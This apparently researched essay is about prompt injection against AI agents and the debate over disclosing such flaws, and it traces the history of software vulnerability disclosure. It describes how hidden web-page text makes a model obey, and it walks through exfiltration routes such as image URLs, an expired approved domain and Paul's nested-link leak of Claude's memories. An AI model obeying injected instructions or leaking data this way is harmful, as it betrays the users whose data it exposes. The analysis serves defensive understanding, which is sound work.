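# Prompt injection, and whether disclosing it before it is exploited helps defenders

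## How a model comes to obey a web page, and what it means to disclose a flaw

Prompt injection is a weakness of software built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An attacker can use it to make the model follow instructions in text that its operator or user meant it to treat as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model does. The term dates from 2022. Attacks can do more harm now because companies connect models to browsers, mailboxes and internal files. A language model connected to tools, so that its output can open a page or send a message, is usually called an agent.

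Researchers who find a prompt injection that works on a real product can report it privately to the company and wait, or they can test in public and publish what worked. People in computer security have argued for decades over the same choice with ordinary software flaws. In much of that debate, they assume the maker can fix a flaw once someone points it out. Whether this holds for prompt injection depends on what happens when a model reads a web page.

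### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one new token from all the tokens so far, adds it to the end, and repeats. Any text that is to influence the output must therefore be in this one sequence, called the context window. In an assistant that reads the web, the sequence holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the user's request, and the text that the tools bring back. Everything gets "glued together", as the programmer Simon Willison puts it. Willison (2025) adds in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that these systems are useful because they follow instructions in text, so developers cannot simply train them to stop.

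Each model comes with a chat template, a fixed format for labeling who contributed each part of its input. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the templates of several small open models. Qwen's puts special markers and the name of a role around each turn, while one of DeepSeek's just writes the word "User" or "Assistant" and a colon. But these labels are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and no separate program checks that the model acts on them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary, which is a limit that ordinary program code enforces whatever the model outputs.

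Companies also write rules about which label outranks which. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that gives each instruction a level of authority. Under the 2024 version, quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the model was to treat any instructions inside tool outputs as information. But a model learns such a rule in training as a tendency, which can fail on a page that nobody anticipated.

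Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, but it has a better remedy. An attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this because the program sends its own command and the surname separately, and the database engine never interprets the surname as a command. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text. David C thinks the comparison has become dangerous because it leads web developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. He argues that a language model only predicts the next token, and that every method of marking the data imposes a distinction between data and instructions that the technology does not have.

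The distinction is missing from the first step of the computation. A model stores its vocabulary as a matrix *E* with one row of numbers for each token, and replaces every incoming token *x* with the row *E*[*x*]. The word "send" gets the same row whether the user typed it or a stranger put it on a web page. The model also tracks each token's position in the sequence, but not who put it there. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, tested how much this matters by multiplying the rows of data tokens by a fixed rotation *R*, so that "send" entered as *E*[*x*] in an instruction and as *R*(*E*[*x*]) in a document. They then trained several open models in the ordinary way, with no examples of attacks. On one standard set of injections, the average success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. The models in the comparison group already had special markers around the data and a prompt explaining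 them, so the lack of a built-in mark seems to be part of the cause. It can hardly be the whole cause, since more than a quarter of the attacks still worked.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied models' internal activations to find out how models identify who is speaking. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for five different roles (system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, tool output) and trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on the activations. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. The classifier gave the passages of reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning under the correct tags and 83% without any tags. The figure was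 also 85% when the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, which should have turned all of it into user text. The models identified reasoning by how the text sounded, and the tags made almost no difference.

The gardening test is a case study on one small open model, though Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models. In a more telling test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier measured the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time when it measured the most. This result is a correlation, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement on most commercial systems because they cannot see the activations. But it fits the common observation that a line on a web page works better as an attack when it reads like something a user would write.

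### From request to answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a page with a recipe for leek soup. The page's owner has written below the recipe, in white text on a white background, that any summary should mention accordions.

The assistant's software first assembles the sequence from the system prompt, the tool descriptions, and the user's request, which includes the address of the page. The model then outputs a short text in an agreed format that names the fetching tool and the address. The sequence so far contains no web content. An ordinary program now retrieves the page and converts it into a form the model can read. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for one such program, describes extracting the full text of the page and passing it to the model as a document block inside the tool's result. The conversion discards colour, so white letters and black letters become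 the same tokens, and a line that no human visitor would notice is as plain to the model as the list of ingredients.

Other products convert pages differently. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes web agents that combine screenshots with the Document Object Model, the browser's structured representation of a page with all its markup. OpenAI's Atlas browser uses the labels that web developers add for screen readers. Even a screenshot can give the model text that the user cannot see. Willison reports a demonstration by the security team of the browser company Brave in which the model picked up text that was too faint for the human eye in an image.

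The software appends the converted page to the sequence and runs the model again. The user has contributed perhaps a dozen tokens. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, by Anthropic's estimate, so the page's owner has written most of the model's input. The model generates its summary token by token from the whole sequence, and the summary covers leeks, potatoes, stock and accordions. Nobody has broken into anything. The fetching program worked as intended, the user made an innocent request, and the page's owner only edited his own page.

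An irrelevant word does no harm, but suppose the same assistant can also search the user's mailbox and send messages, and the hidden line is an instruction to do both. The model may then output a tool call instead of a summary. The software searches the mail, as it would for any search the model requested, and appends the result. The model runs again and outputs a second call, to send a message containing what it found. The user has allowed the assistant to take each of these actions, and may still receive a good summary of the soup recipe at the end.

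Because the software only ever appends, the hidden line also stays in view for the rest of the task. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, write the rule as

*c*ₖ = *c*ₖ₋₁ ⊕ τₖ

where *c*ₖ is the context after step *k*, τₖ is the record of what the agent has done and received, and ⊕ means adding it to the end. They measured the effect on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks, with an agent that had no defences. In tasks of four steps, injected text that arrived in the first step succeeded 60.5% of the time, against 15.4% for the second step, 5.9% for the third and none for the fourth. Wen and colleagues put this down to repeated exposure, since the model processes the injected text afresh at every later decision. A plainer reason probably contributes: text that arrives in the last step leaves the agent few occasions to do anything about it.

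### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The soup page is a case of indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in content that the system fetches. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term, and one of its first demonstrations used invisible text on a page that Microsoft's Bing Chat had open. In a direct injection, the instructions arrive in what the user types. For example, a translation service tells its model to translate whatever the customer enters, but a customer enters an order to write a poem, and the model takes it as a command instead of as data to translate.

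A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its own rules, typically to get an answer that the company has trained it to refuse. The techniques overlap with those of direct injection, and writers differ on where to draw the line. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged source, such as the system prompt. For disclosure, it matters more who gets hurt. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot wants the result, whereas the victim of an indirect injection has asked for, say, a summary and does not know that a third person is involved. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* bases its definition on this third party, who is neither the user nor the AI. Willison complains that developers who confuse jailbreaking with injection conclude that the model's maker has to deal with the problem, because a rude or dangerous answer would embarrass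 it, and so leave their own users exposed.

### Three conditions for data theft

Most of the serious cases are thefts, which require more than a model that obeys injected instructions. Willison lists three conditions for them, which he calls the lethal trifecta: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content (text or images that an attacker can influence), and it can communicate with the outside. An attacker can instruct an agent that meets all three to find the data and then send it out, a step called exfiltration.

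If the agent has no access to private data, an attack through the soup page can still spoil the summary but cannot steal that data. Atlas's logged-out mode applies this idea by visiting sites without the user's accounts, and OpenAI recommends it for tasks such as researching a holiday. If the agent reads only trusted content, such as files the user wrote, the attacker's text never reaches the model. This restriction is hard to apply to a product whose purpose is to read the web. A mailbox is also untrusted, because anybody can send mail to it, and a list of approved websites helps only if strangers cannot post comments there.

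Willison judges that the last of the three, the agent's ability to send data out, is usually the easiest to block, though it is also easy to overlook. An agent can leak data without a "send" button. A web address can carry arbitrary text after the name of the site, and the server that receives the request can log it, so an agent that merely loads an image from an attacker's site can deliver a customer's email address with the request. Willison reviewed more than a dozen reported cases from 2023 to 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others, and found that the vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking this route, which left the model as susceptible to injected instructions as before.

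Such a block is only as good as its list of approved domains. Salesforce let its business agent load images only from approved domains, but had let one of those domains expire. Researchers from Noma Security registered it and, as Willison recounts, showed customer data arriving in their server's logs. Salesforce then corrected the list and stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted domains.

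OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two broader terms. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Sending data to a stranger is one sink. An agent that can delete files or buy things has others, and preventing data from leaving does not protect against those.

### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and non-disclosure

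Anyone who discovers that a product meets the three conditions, and that its model obeys a web page, has information that is useful to the company, its customers and thieves. Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw to everyone as early as possible, whether or not a fix exists. This lets customers protect themselves immediately, but it also lets thieves exploit the flaw immediately. Coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, means reporting the flaw privately and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. Those who know of the flaw agree to keep it secret until then, and this period is called the embargo. Non-disclosure means the details never become public, either because the finder keeps quiet or sells them, or because the company fixes the product without publishing them.

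The company itself may also find the flaw. OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* reports that the company's own testers discover new attack strategies before they appear in real attacks. A company that finds a flaw itself decides how much to disclose. Companies often offer outsiders a bug bounty, a payment for reporting flaws privately. A report normally includes a proof of concept, a demonstration that somebody can exploit the flaw.

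An embargo protects customers only until someone else finds the same flaw, which is called rediscovery. Silence does little harm if rediscovery is rare, but if it is common, silence mainly keeps customers ignorant. Prompt injection adds another difficulty because "the flaw" can refer to several things, and not all of them have an owner who could fix them during an embargo.

### What exactly gets disclosed

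A case that Willison (2026) described in July 2026 lets us separate them. Anthropic's Claude chat keeps memories of past conversations and can fetch web pages. To prevent data from leaking through web requests, Anthropic had used ordinary code to restrict the fetching tool to addresses that the user had entered or that earlier results had contained, so it could not open an address the model had composed. Ayush Paul noticed that "earlier results" included links on pages the tool had already fetched. He built a site of nested links, one for each letter of the alphabet, and obtained the user's name, home city and employer from the order in which Claude opened them. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links found on fetched pages.

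| What one can disclose | In this case |
|---|---|
| The class of weakness | Text on a web page can command the model that reads it |
| The affected product | Claude's chat can leak what it remembers about a user |
| The attack chain: the route from injected text to harm, through one product's permissions and connections | A fetched page offers links, the tool may follow them, and the choice of links reaches the attacker's server |
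| The attack string: the wording that made one model obey on one occasion | The notice on Paul's site that persuaded Claude to start on the links |

There is little reason to keep the class of flaw secret. No company can issue a repair for all products built on language models, so an embargo would have no natural end, and developers who have not heard of the class would go on building agents that meet all three conditions. David C accordingly lists awareness among developers as his first measure. Attackers also learn from the announcement, but defenders who know the class can limit what an agent may do before anyone attacks it.

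Disclosing that a particular product is vulnerable helps its customers, who can log out, disconnect the mailbox or stop using it. Sometimes only they can act, because people now assemble agents from different makers' tools, and Willison points out that no single vendor can protect a combination the user put together. Disclosure also helps attackers find a target. They probably learn less from it than they would with ordinary software, since anyone who knows the three conditions can guess from a list of features which products are worth trying.

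The attack chain comes closest to a traditional software flaw. Paul's chain relied on one permission in one company's code, which the company could withdraw. Until it did, the chain would have worked for anyone able to write a persuasive notice, so an embargo has a purpose and can end when the permission is withdrawn. Publication then helps other companies check whether their own fetching tools follow links in the same way. Paul's finding was also a rediscovery. Anthropic paid no bounty for it, on the ground that it had already found the hole itself, so at least two parties knew of the hole while it was still open.

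The hardest arguments to settle are about whether to publish the attack string, because secrecy and publication each achieve less than their supporters think. Strings are unreliable. OpenAI describes one reported attack on ChatGPT that worked in half of its trials with the same user request. Strings are also easy to replace, since an instruction can be rephrased in endless ways and a filter that blocks the published wording will miss the next one. Withholding an old string therefore does little to hinder a capable attacker, although it may stop someone who can only copy. Publication lets other researchers repeat the test, which is why Greshake and colleagues printed all of their strings in 2023. It also gives companies training material. Ye and colleagues argue that present models resist injections mostly by recognising patterns they have seen before. If so, training on a published string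 would protect against close variants and not much else. Their work on style also suggests that, if a model judges text by how it sounds, publishing an effective string may show attackers a style of writing that works on other models and products.

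## How computer security came to publish its flaws, up to 2002

People argued over whether to publish security flaws long before software existed. In 1851 A. C. Hobbs, an American locksmith, picked English locks by Bramah and Chubb that were reputed to be impossible to pick. Some people thought it wrong to discuss such weaknesses in public, because thieves would learn from it. The *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), by Hobbs and George Dodd, replied that rogues "already know much more than we can teach them". It added that telling Londoners how dealers adulterated their milk had taught buyers to be careful without teaching the dealers anything new. Some credit the passage to the book's editor, Charles Tomlinson.

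He gives no evidence of what rogues knew, and a passage in George Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* suggests that the facts were less simple. Its writer complains that Hobbs had taught his method to every lock-picker in England who had the tools and the fingers for it. Yet the writer also says that the method had been in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* for nearly twenty years, and that fortunately very few people knew this. Hobbs gave thieves a reason to look up a method they could already have found in print.

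### Zardoz and CERT

Computer administrators first tried sharing information about flaws only among themselves. From 1989 to 1991 Neil Gorsuch ran a mailing list called Security-Digest, better known as Zardoz, whose members were mostly administrators of Unix, an operating system common on the early internet. Members described weaknesses in their systems and where to find them. Gorsuch approved each subscriber himself, mainly by checking that the request came from an account that an administrator would have. Members often worried that this check was not enough, and the postings did leak. Intruders sought copies of the archive because it described holes that most people had not closed. Hackers widely knew that the postings circulated, and the hacker magazine *Phrack* joked about it. A later poster on Bugtraq, the open list that followed, recalled that ready-made exploits (programs or instructions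 for using a flaw) had also been available through Zardoz and a similar list called Core.

The US government funded a more official attempt, the CERT Coordination Center, in 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm had disrupted thousands of machines. CERT verified the flaws people reported, told the vendors (the companies that made the software), and published the details with the fix once one existed. *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) explains that this often failed because vendors had no reason to hurry while CERT waited for them, and many flaws went unfixed for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish. By then, CERT had limited the wait to 45 days, although paying subscribers got the information at once.

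### Bugtraq

Scott Chasin started Bugtraq on 5 November 1993, in large part because of CERT's failings. Members could publish a flaw there whether or not the vendor had acted on it. In *FROM THE MODERATOR*, Chasin (1994) reminded some 2,000 members that the list was for detailed discussion of Unix security holes, how to exploit them and how to fix them. He added that it was not about breaking into systems. Anyone who learned there how to exploit a hole could still use it to break in if they chose to.

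Elias Levy, who moderated the list from 1996 to October 2001, later said that vendors in the early days made no patches, so members concentrated on fixing the software. By his account, Bugtraq was primarily a way for administrators to help themselves. Someone who read about a hole could often switch off the faulty program or change its settings the same day, without waiting for the vendor. The list had about 27,500 subscribers when Levy spoke to Network Command (1999), and over 40,000 six months later.

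Other people published flaws to force vendors to act. In *Hacking Security*, Goerzen and Coleman describe hackers of the mid-1990s who reported flaws to companies and were told the flaws were only "theoretical". Two groups went well beyond describing flaws. The L0pht adopted the slogan "make the theoretical practical" and released a program that recovered passwords from Windows machines. The Cult of the Dead Cow released Back Orifice, which let even an unskilled person control a Windows computer remotely, with or without the owner's consent. Microsoft replied that the hackers were the danger.

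### Antisec, Culp and the Full Disclosure list

Some hackers wanted fewer flaws published. Around 1999, a manifesto on a site called anti.security.is asked hackers to stop releasing flaws and exploits that were not already public. The manifesto's supporters, known as Antisec, believed that security companies used disclosure to frighten customers into buying firewalls and antivirus software. According to Goerzen and Coleman, many of them held the almost aristocratic view that only the underground should have such knowledge. When persuasion failed, a group called ~el8 set out to eliminate the public outlets for exploits and attacked well-known security professionals. Antisec's followers broke into the systems of so many professionals that the victims began to see being hacked as a rite of passage.

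In the 1999 interview, Levy had wondered why nobody had written a new worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine, since it was not very difficult. Several people wrote worms in 2001, and Microsoft's objection came after a bad year for its customers. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, named Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda, and put the damage in the billions of dollars. *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) blamed the security community for giving the worms' writers "blueprints". Culp used "information anarchy" to mean publishing explicit, step-by-step instructions for exploiting a flaw, without regard for how people might use them.

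Culp wanted researchers to tell the vendor about a flaw, work with it while it made a patch, and then publish which products the flaw affected, how much harm an attacker could do, and how users could protect themselves, but not how to exploit it. His essay set no deadline for the vendor, though within weeks Microsoft was proposing a 30-day secrecy period. According to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001), large companies and security vendors liked the essay and nearly everyone else panned it.

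Bugtraq itself was by then too restrained for some of its readers. On 9 July 2002 Len Rose created a new list called Full Disclosure, with very light moderation, for people who thought Bugtraq had changed for the worse. Rose argued that full disclosure was the only way to give everyone, and not just insiders, the information they needed. About a week later came the news that Symantec, an antivirus company, was buying SecurityFocus, which owned Bugtraq. Researchers later noticed that their posts to Bugtraq appeared late, while Symantec used information from some of them in a paid service. (Bugtraq went quiet in 2021 and reopened under new ownership in August 2026.)

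### The case for publishing

In a 2001 essay, Schneier compares secrecy with publication by imagining a graph, without numbers, of the danger from a single flaw over time. The danger is small while nobody knows of the flaw. It rises as news spreads, jumps when someone writes a program that exploits the flaw automatically, and falls after the vendor issues a patch, though never to zero, because many people do not install it. Schneier calls the area under the curve the window of exposure. Supporters of secrecy hope to minimize this area by keeping the curve low, while supporters of publication hope to do so by bringing the curve down sooner.

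The argument that publication makes the area smaller has four premises:

- Attackers may already know of the flaw.
- Vendors act under pressure.
- Users who know of the flaw can protect themselves.
- Somebody can make a fix, and people will install it.

The reasons for publishing a flaw may not all apply in every case. Public pressure is unnecessary if a vendor promptly fixes its software after a private report. Even when no fix is possible, a warning may still help people who can switch the product off.

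### Attackers may already know

Schneier wrote that attackers had sometimes known of a flaw for months or years before the vendor found out. Levy (2001), in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*, gave an example from that summer. The Code Red worm, which attacked Microsoft's web server, was based on an earlier worm that had used a different flaw in the same server. Someone had written the earlier worm even though no details of its flaw were public.

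Levy also doubted that a small group could keep a secret. Some people had proposed a closed group of vendors, security companies and experts who would share full details, while the public learned only that a flaw existed. Levy replied that this was much like Zardoz, and named several flaws that had leaked to intruders even from smaller groups. He thought CERT's paid scheme was no safer, because any criminal with a business name, a post office box and a website could, at least in theory, buy early notice for $2,500 a year.

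Culp had evidence that attackers do learn from publications. All five worms he cited used flaws for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions. Some even reused the published code and file names, which is hard to explain unless their writers had read the instructions. But Levy had already disputed this for Code Red, two months before Culp's essay. The security firm eEye had described the flaw in detail, but the worm exploited it by a different and more sophisticated method. Levy accepted that the flaw's announcement had apparently triggered the worm, but thought Microsoft's own notice was as likely to have done so as eEye's. If he was right, Culp's rule would not have prevented Code Red, because Microsoft would still have announced the flaw.

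The Antisec manifesto accepts this premise but draws the opposite conclusion. It admits that prominent underground groups kept exploits for months or even years, and released them only when the code had leaked or become obsolete, but it denies that this left the world at the groups' mercy. It argues that the harm began when an exploit reached Bugtraq and "kids across the world" downloaded it to attack unprepared administrators. The manifesto was vouching for its own side's restraint, which outsiders could hardly check.

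Schneier largely agreed with them about the downloaders, though. He argued that once somebody has written a tool, anyone can use it regardless of skill, and copies cost nothing, so the danger grows "by orders of magnitude". He thought it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits, but he defended demonstration code as part of research. He admitted that the two are hard to distinguish. The L0pht's password program, for example, later went on sale as a tool for network administrators.

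So the premise holds best for skilled attackers, who can find a flaw or hear of it privately. It is much weaker for people who can only run programs that others have written, and there were a great many of them in 2001.

### Vendors act under pressure

Schneier returned to the subject in January 2007 with the essay people now quote most often, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. His main argument is economic. Flaws harm a vendor's customers much more than the vendor, so a self-interested company will treat them as a public relations problem. Customers who want flaws fixed must therefore make that problem worse.

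He supports this with a short history. At first researchers sent details privately, and the companies ignored them. Then researchers announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, and the companies called it theoretical until somebody exploited it. Companies began fixing flaws only when researchers published everything. Some companies then joined with researchers to promote responsible disclosure. Schneier thought this was a good idea, but one that works "only as long as full disclosure is the threat". A 2006 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *"Faux" Disclosure*, had made a similar point in answer to Schneier's earlier claim that only full disclosure forces companies to fix things, arguing that the threat of it is what forces them. The difference matters in practice because researchers can keep up the threat while publishing few working exploits, provided that companies believe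 they would publish.

Culp, by contrast, wrote that publishing instructions for exploiting flaws endangered the progress vendors had made in discussing them openly. He argued that a vendor's first duty is to its customers, and that if openness inevitably led to attacks, vendors would have to "find other ways to protect their customers". Schneier read this as a threat. He also noticed that Culp, who ran the office that received reports of flaws, had nowhere promised to get them fixed quickly.

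Others distrusted the people applying the pressure. Marcus Ranum, a security engineer, set out his view alongside Schneier's 2007 essay. According to the summary in *seeking comments on disclosure articles* (smcalearney, 2007), he considered disclosure a marketing ploy that had produced a "grey-market economy in exploits". This is close to Antisec's complaint about the security industry, though Ranum worked in it. Schneier had conceded part of this in 2001, when he called publication a play for publicity and said he was tired of companies that publish flaws to sell their own products. But he added that a selfish motive does not make the information bad.

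By the early 2000s, even Microsoft was hiring hackers, and companies were working with them on policies for coordinated disclosure. Schneier credits full disclosure with changing vendors' behavior. Goerzen and Coleman also give hackers much of the credit, but they write that the dotcom boom and the US government's fear of an attack on critical infrastructure helped make security a serious matter in the same period. The sequence of events fits Schneier's argument but doesn't show how much publication achieved by itself.

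### Users can protect themselves

Culp argued that administrators gain nothing from knowing how an attack works. In his view, they need only the vendor's instructions to install a patch or change a setting, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. A columnist for The Register (2001) replied that this might be true of small or tightly controlled networks, but that administrators of larger ones need exploit code to make sure their machines are secure. Schneier added that demonstration code is the only way to check whether a vendor's patch works.

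Administrators also depend on people who make security tools. Levy observed that few makers of scanners and intrusion detectors had updated their products to find the flaw behind Code Red's predecessor, because so little about the flaw was public. The secrecy therefore left even customers who had never read an advisory less safe. Culp accepted that diagnostic tools were useful, and suggested building ones that do no damage and only a legitimate administrator can run. Where this was impossible, he thought it better not to build the tool.

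Antisec's manifesto describes a different administrator, one who is unprepared and learns of the exploit when someone uses it against him. Levy acknowledged in a message to Bugtraq that detailed disclosure benefits people who care about security and hurts those who do not keep up in the short term, though he hoped it would help them too in the longer term. He doubted that the first group would give up the benefit to spare the second. Levy was candid about who is harmed, but he did not show that this is fair to them or that the long-term benefit would follow.

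### A fix can be made and installed

Publishing a flaw can shorten the window of exposure only if the flaw then gets fixed on users' machines. Culp's strongest point against the other side was that vendors had issued patches for all the flaws long before the worms appeared, in some cases as much as a year before, and few people had installed them. In Dennis Fisher's *Policing the Virus Defenders*, Russ Cooper, who ran a separate mailing list on Windows security, said he was surprised that so many systems were unpatched. Culp and Cooper both opposed the way researchers were publishing flaws. Culp took the unpatched machines as proof that publishing exploits does not frighten users into defending themselves.

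Schneier did not blame the administrators, writing that there were too many patches and that vendors had written many of them sloppily and tested them poorly. Levy noted that some vendors needed several attempts to get a patch right, and asked what customers should do when a vendor would not cooperate, no longer maintained the product or no longer existed. A vendor also cannot always release a fix and keep the flaw secret. Levy pointed out that an update to open-source software, whose code anyone can read, reveals what was wrong with the old version.

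Culp's complaint also counts against his own proposal. If administrators ignored patches even when exploits were public, a quieter announcement was unlikely to persuade them. Withholding the instructions might still have given administrators more time by making worms harder to write. Culp expected clever criminals to keep writing them and hoped only to "raise the bar".

Installing a fix is less of a problem for today's chat assistants, because the company runs the software and can change it for everyone at once. Making the fix is harder. A company can close a particular attack chain, as Anthropic did with Claude's fetching tool, but it has no patch that stops a model from ever obeying instructions in a web page. Schneier made an exception for similar flaws in 2001, when he opposed publishing vulnerabilities in critical systems "that cannot be easily fixed" and whose exploitation would cause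 serious harm. His example was air traffic control.

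## Deadlines, and attempts to measure what disclosure does, 2002 to 2021

For most software flaws, which are easier to fix than those in an air traffic control system, vendors and researchers gradually settled on coordinated disclosure as a compromise. An early version was RFPolicy, released in 2000 by a hacker called Rain Forest Puppy, who had also published one of the first descriptions of SQL injection. It gave a vendor five working days to answer a report. If the vendor answered, the finder was to help it reproduce the flaw, and to delay publication if the vendor gave good reasons. If the vendor never answered, or later broke off contact for more than five working days, the finder was to publish. The policy set no deadline for repairing the flaw.

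*Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) proposed a fuller procedure. Steve Christey worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and Chris Wysopal had belonged to the L0pht. Their draft required a vendor to confirm receipt of a report within 7 days. The vendor was expected to give a clear response within 10 days and try to fix the flaw within 30, and had to explain why if it could not. Once a fix was out, the vendor could ask the finder to withhold details useful to attackers for up to 30 more days, to give customers time to install it. If the vendor ran out of time, the finder was to announce the flaw together with a coordinator, a third party such as CERT.

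The draft also told finders to grant extensions to a vendor acting in good faith. It acknowledged that 30 days might be too short when the cause was an insecure design, and it set no limit on extensions, so a finder still had to judge whether a slow vendor was trying. Christey and Wysopal did not expect withholding details to achieve much, because anyone with a patch could work out what it had changed and infer the flaw. They added that for some flaws, any published details may let someone exploit them. This is often true of a successful injected prompt, because the text that demonstrates the flaw is also the attack.

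Christey and Wysopal submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, and withdrew it within weeks. Fisher (2002), in *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*, reported that the heads of the task force's security section thought the subject did not fit its mission. Critics had also complained that the definition of "responsible" was too narrow and that the wording let vendors discourage disclosure. An industry group, the Organization for Internet Safety, later based its guidelines on the draft. Microsoft eventually asked people to say "coordinated" instead of "responsible", which had implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible.

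### Bounties and the 90-day deadline

In 2002, vendors and others seldom paid people who reported flaws, as Christey and Wysopal noted. This changed as security companies began buying flaws from outsiders and browser makers such as Mozilla and Google set up bug bounties. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) cites payments of up to $10,000 from two of these security companies' programs, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, and prizes of up to $60,000 for exploits against Google's Chrome browser. About 10% of the flaws disclosed between 2000 and 2007 came through the security companies' programs.

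A bounty usually pays the finder both for reporting a flaw and for agreeing not to publish it before it is fixed. It gives researchers a reason to report privately that does not depend on threatening the vendor. But vendors compete with buyers who want flaws to stay unfixed so that they can use them. Bilge and Dumitras cite prices of up to $500,000 in this market, which is secretive but legal. In 2009 three well-known researchers announced a campaign called "No More Free Bugs", arguing that companies were profiting from unpaid work.

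Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. The team made the time limit much firmer. It gave every vendor 90 days from the report, or 7 days if attackers were already exploiting the flaw, and then published the details whether or not a fix existed. Christey and Wysopal had asked finders to decide case by case whether a vendor deserved more time, but Project Zero applied its deadline regardless of how cooperative the vendor was.

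Under the rule, Project Zero published a Windows flaw in January 2015, two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch. Microsoft said the decision felt like a "gotcha" that left customers to suffer. The next month, Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that had already scheduled a fix. It also reported that vendors had met the 90-day deadline for 85% of the 154 flaws they had fixed so far, and for 95% of the more recent ones. These figures suggest that most vendors could meet the deadline, but they leave out flaws that nobody had fixed yet, and there was no comparison group of vendors without a deadline.

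In 2021 Project Zero started waiting another 30 days before publishing technical details if the vendor had fixed the flaw on time. Christey and Wysopal had proposed much the same grace period 19 years earlier, for the same reason. Project Zero changed its practice again in 2025. Other organisations chose different deadlines, such as CERT's 45 days and the Zero Day Initiative's 120. The choice of deadline rested largely on what people thought vendors could manage, but economists had been trying since the early 2000s to measure how publication affected vendors and attackers.

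### Whether publication makes vendors faster

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) tested Schneier's claim that vendors act under pressure. It combined records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, and compared how soon vendors patched public flaws with how soon they patched those still secret. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Open-source vendors patched faster than others, and vendors patched severe flaws sooner.

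The comparison is difficult because finders do not choose at random which flaws to publish. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response* (2016) reanalysed data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and his coauthors had shared. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched longer than privately disclosed ones. The blog suggests that finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and that vendors hurried to fix those because they were dangerous. It then fitted a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor changes the chance that a patch appears at a given time. After allowing for severity and other factors, the blog concluded that patches took 35% longer after private disclosure, or 63% longer in a revised version.

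The coefficients printed in the blog seem to contradict this conclusion. In this kind of Cox model, a positive coefficient means an earlier patch. The coefficients for severity and open source are positive, but so is the average effect that the blog calculates for private disclosure. Unless Shape of Code labelled that variable the wrong way round, the model implies that vendors patch faster after private reports. The model also fits the data poorly, as the blog admits, so this result does not refute the finding by Arora and colleagues. It does make the size of the effect less certain, because the estimate depends on how well the analyst separates publicity from severity.

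Even if the 29-day figure is right, it does not measure the effect of having no disclosure at all. CERT published flaws after 45 days regardless, so a vendor whose flaw was still secret usually knew it would become public. The study mainly compares publication now with publication soon. If the threat of publication makes vendors patch faster, as the Shostack + Friends Blog argued, it would speed up patches in both groups, and the comparison would miss much of its effect.

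*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, uses a mathematical model to examine how long a vendor should get before a vulnerability is disclosed. A public body such as CERT sets a protected period, and the vendor then decides when to release its patch. The vendor bears only part of its customers' losses, so it prefers to release the patch later than would be best for everybody. The public body can bring the patch forward by shortening the period. Giving the vendor longer does not always produce a better patch, and the best period is shorter when some users can protect themselves with a workaround. In some cases, however, workarounds raise the total cost, because the users who apply them leave the others worse off. The model formalizes Schneier's economic argument and depends on the same assumption about who bears the losses.

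### Attacks before and after disclosure

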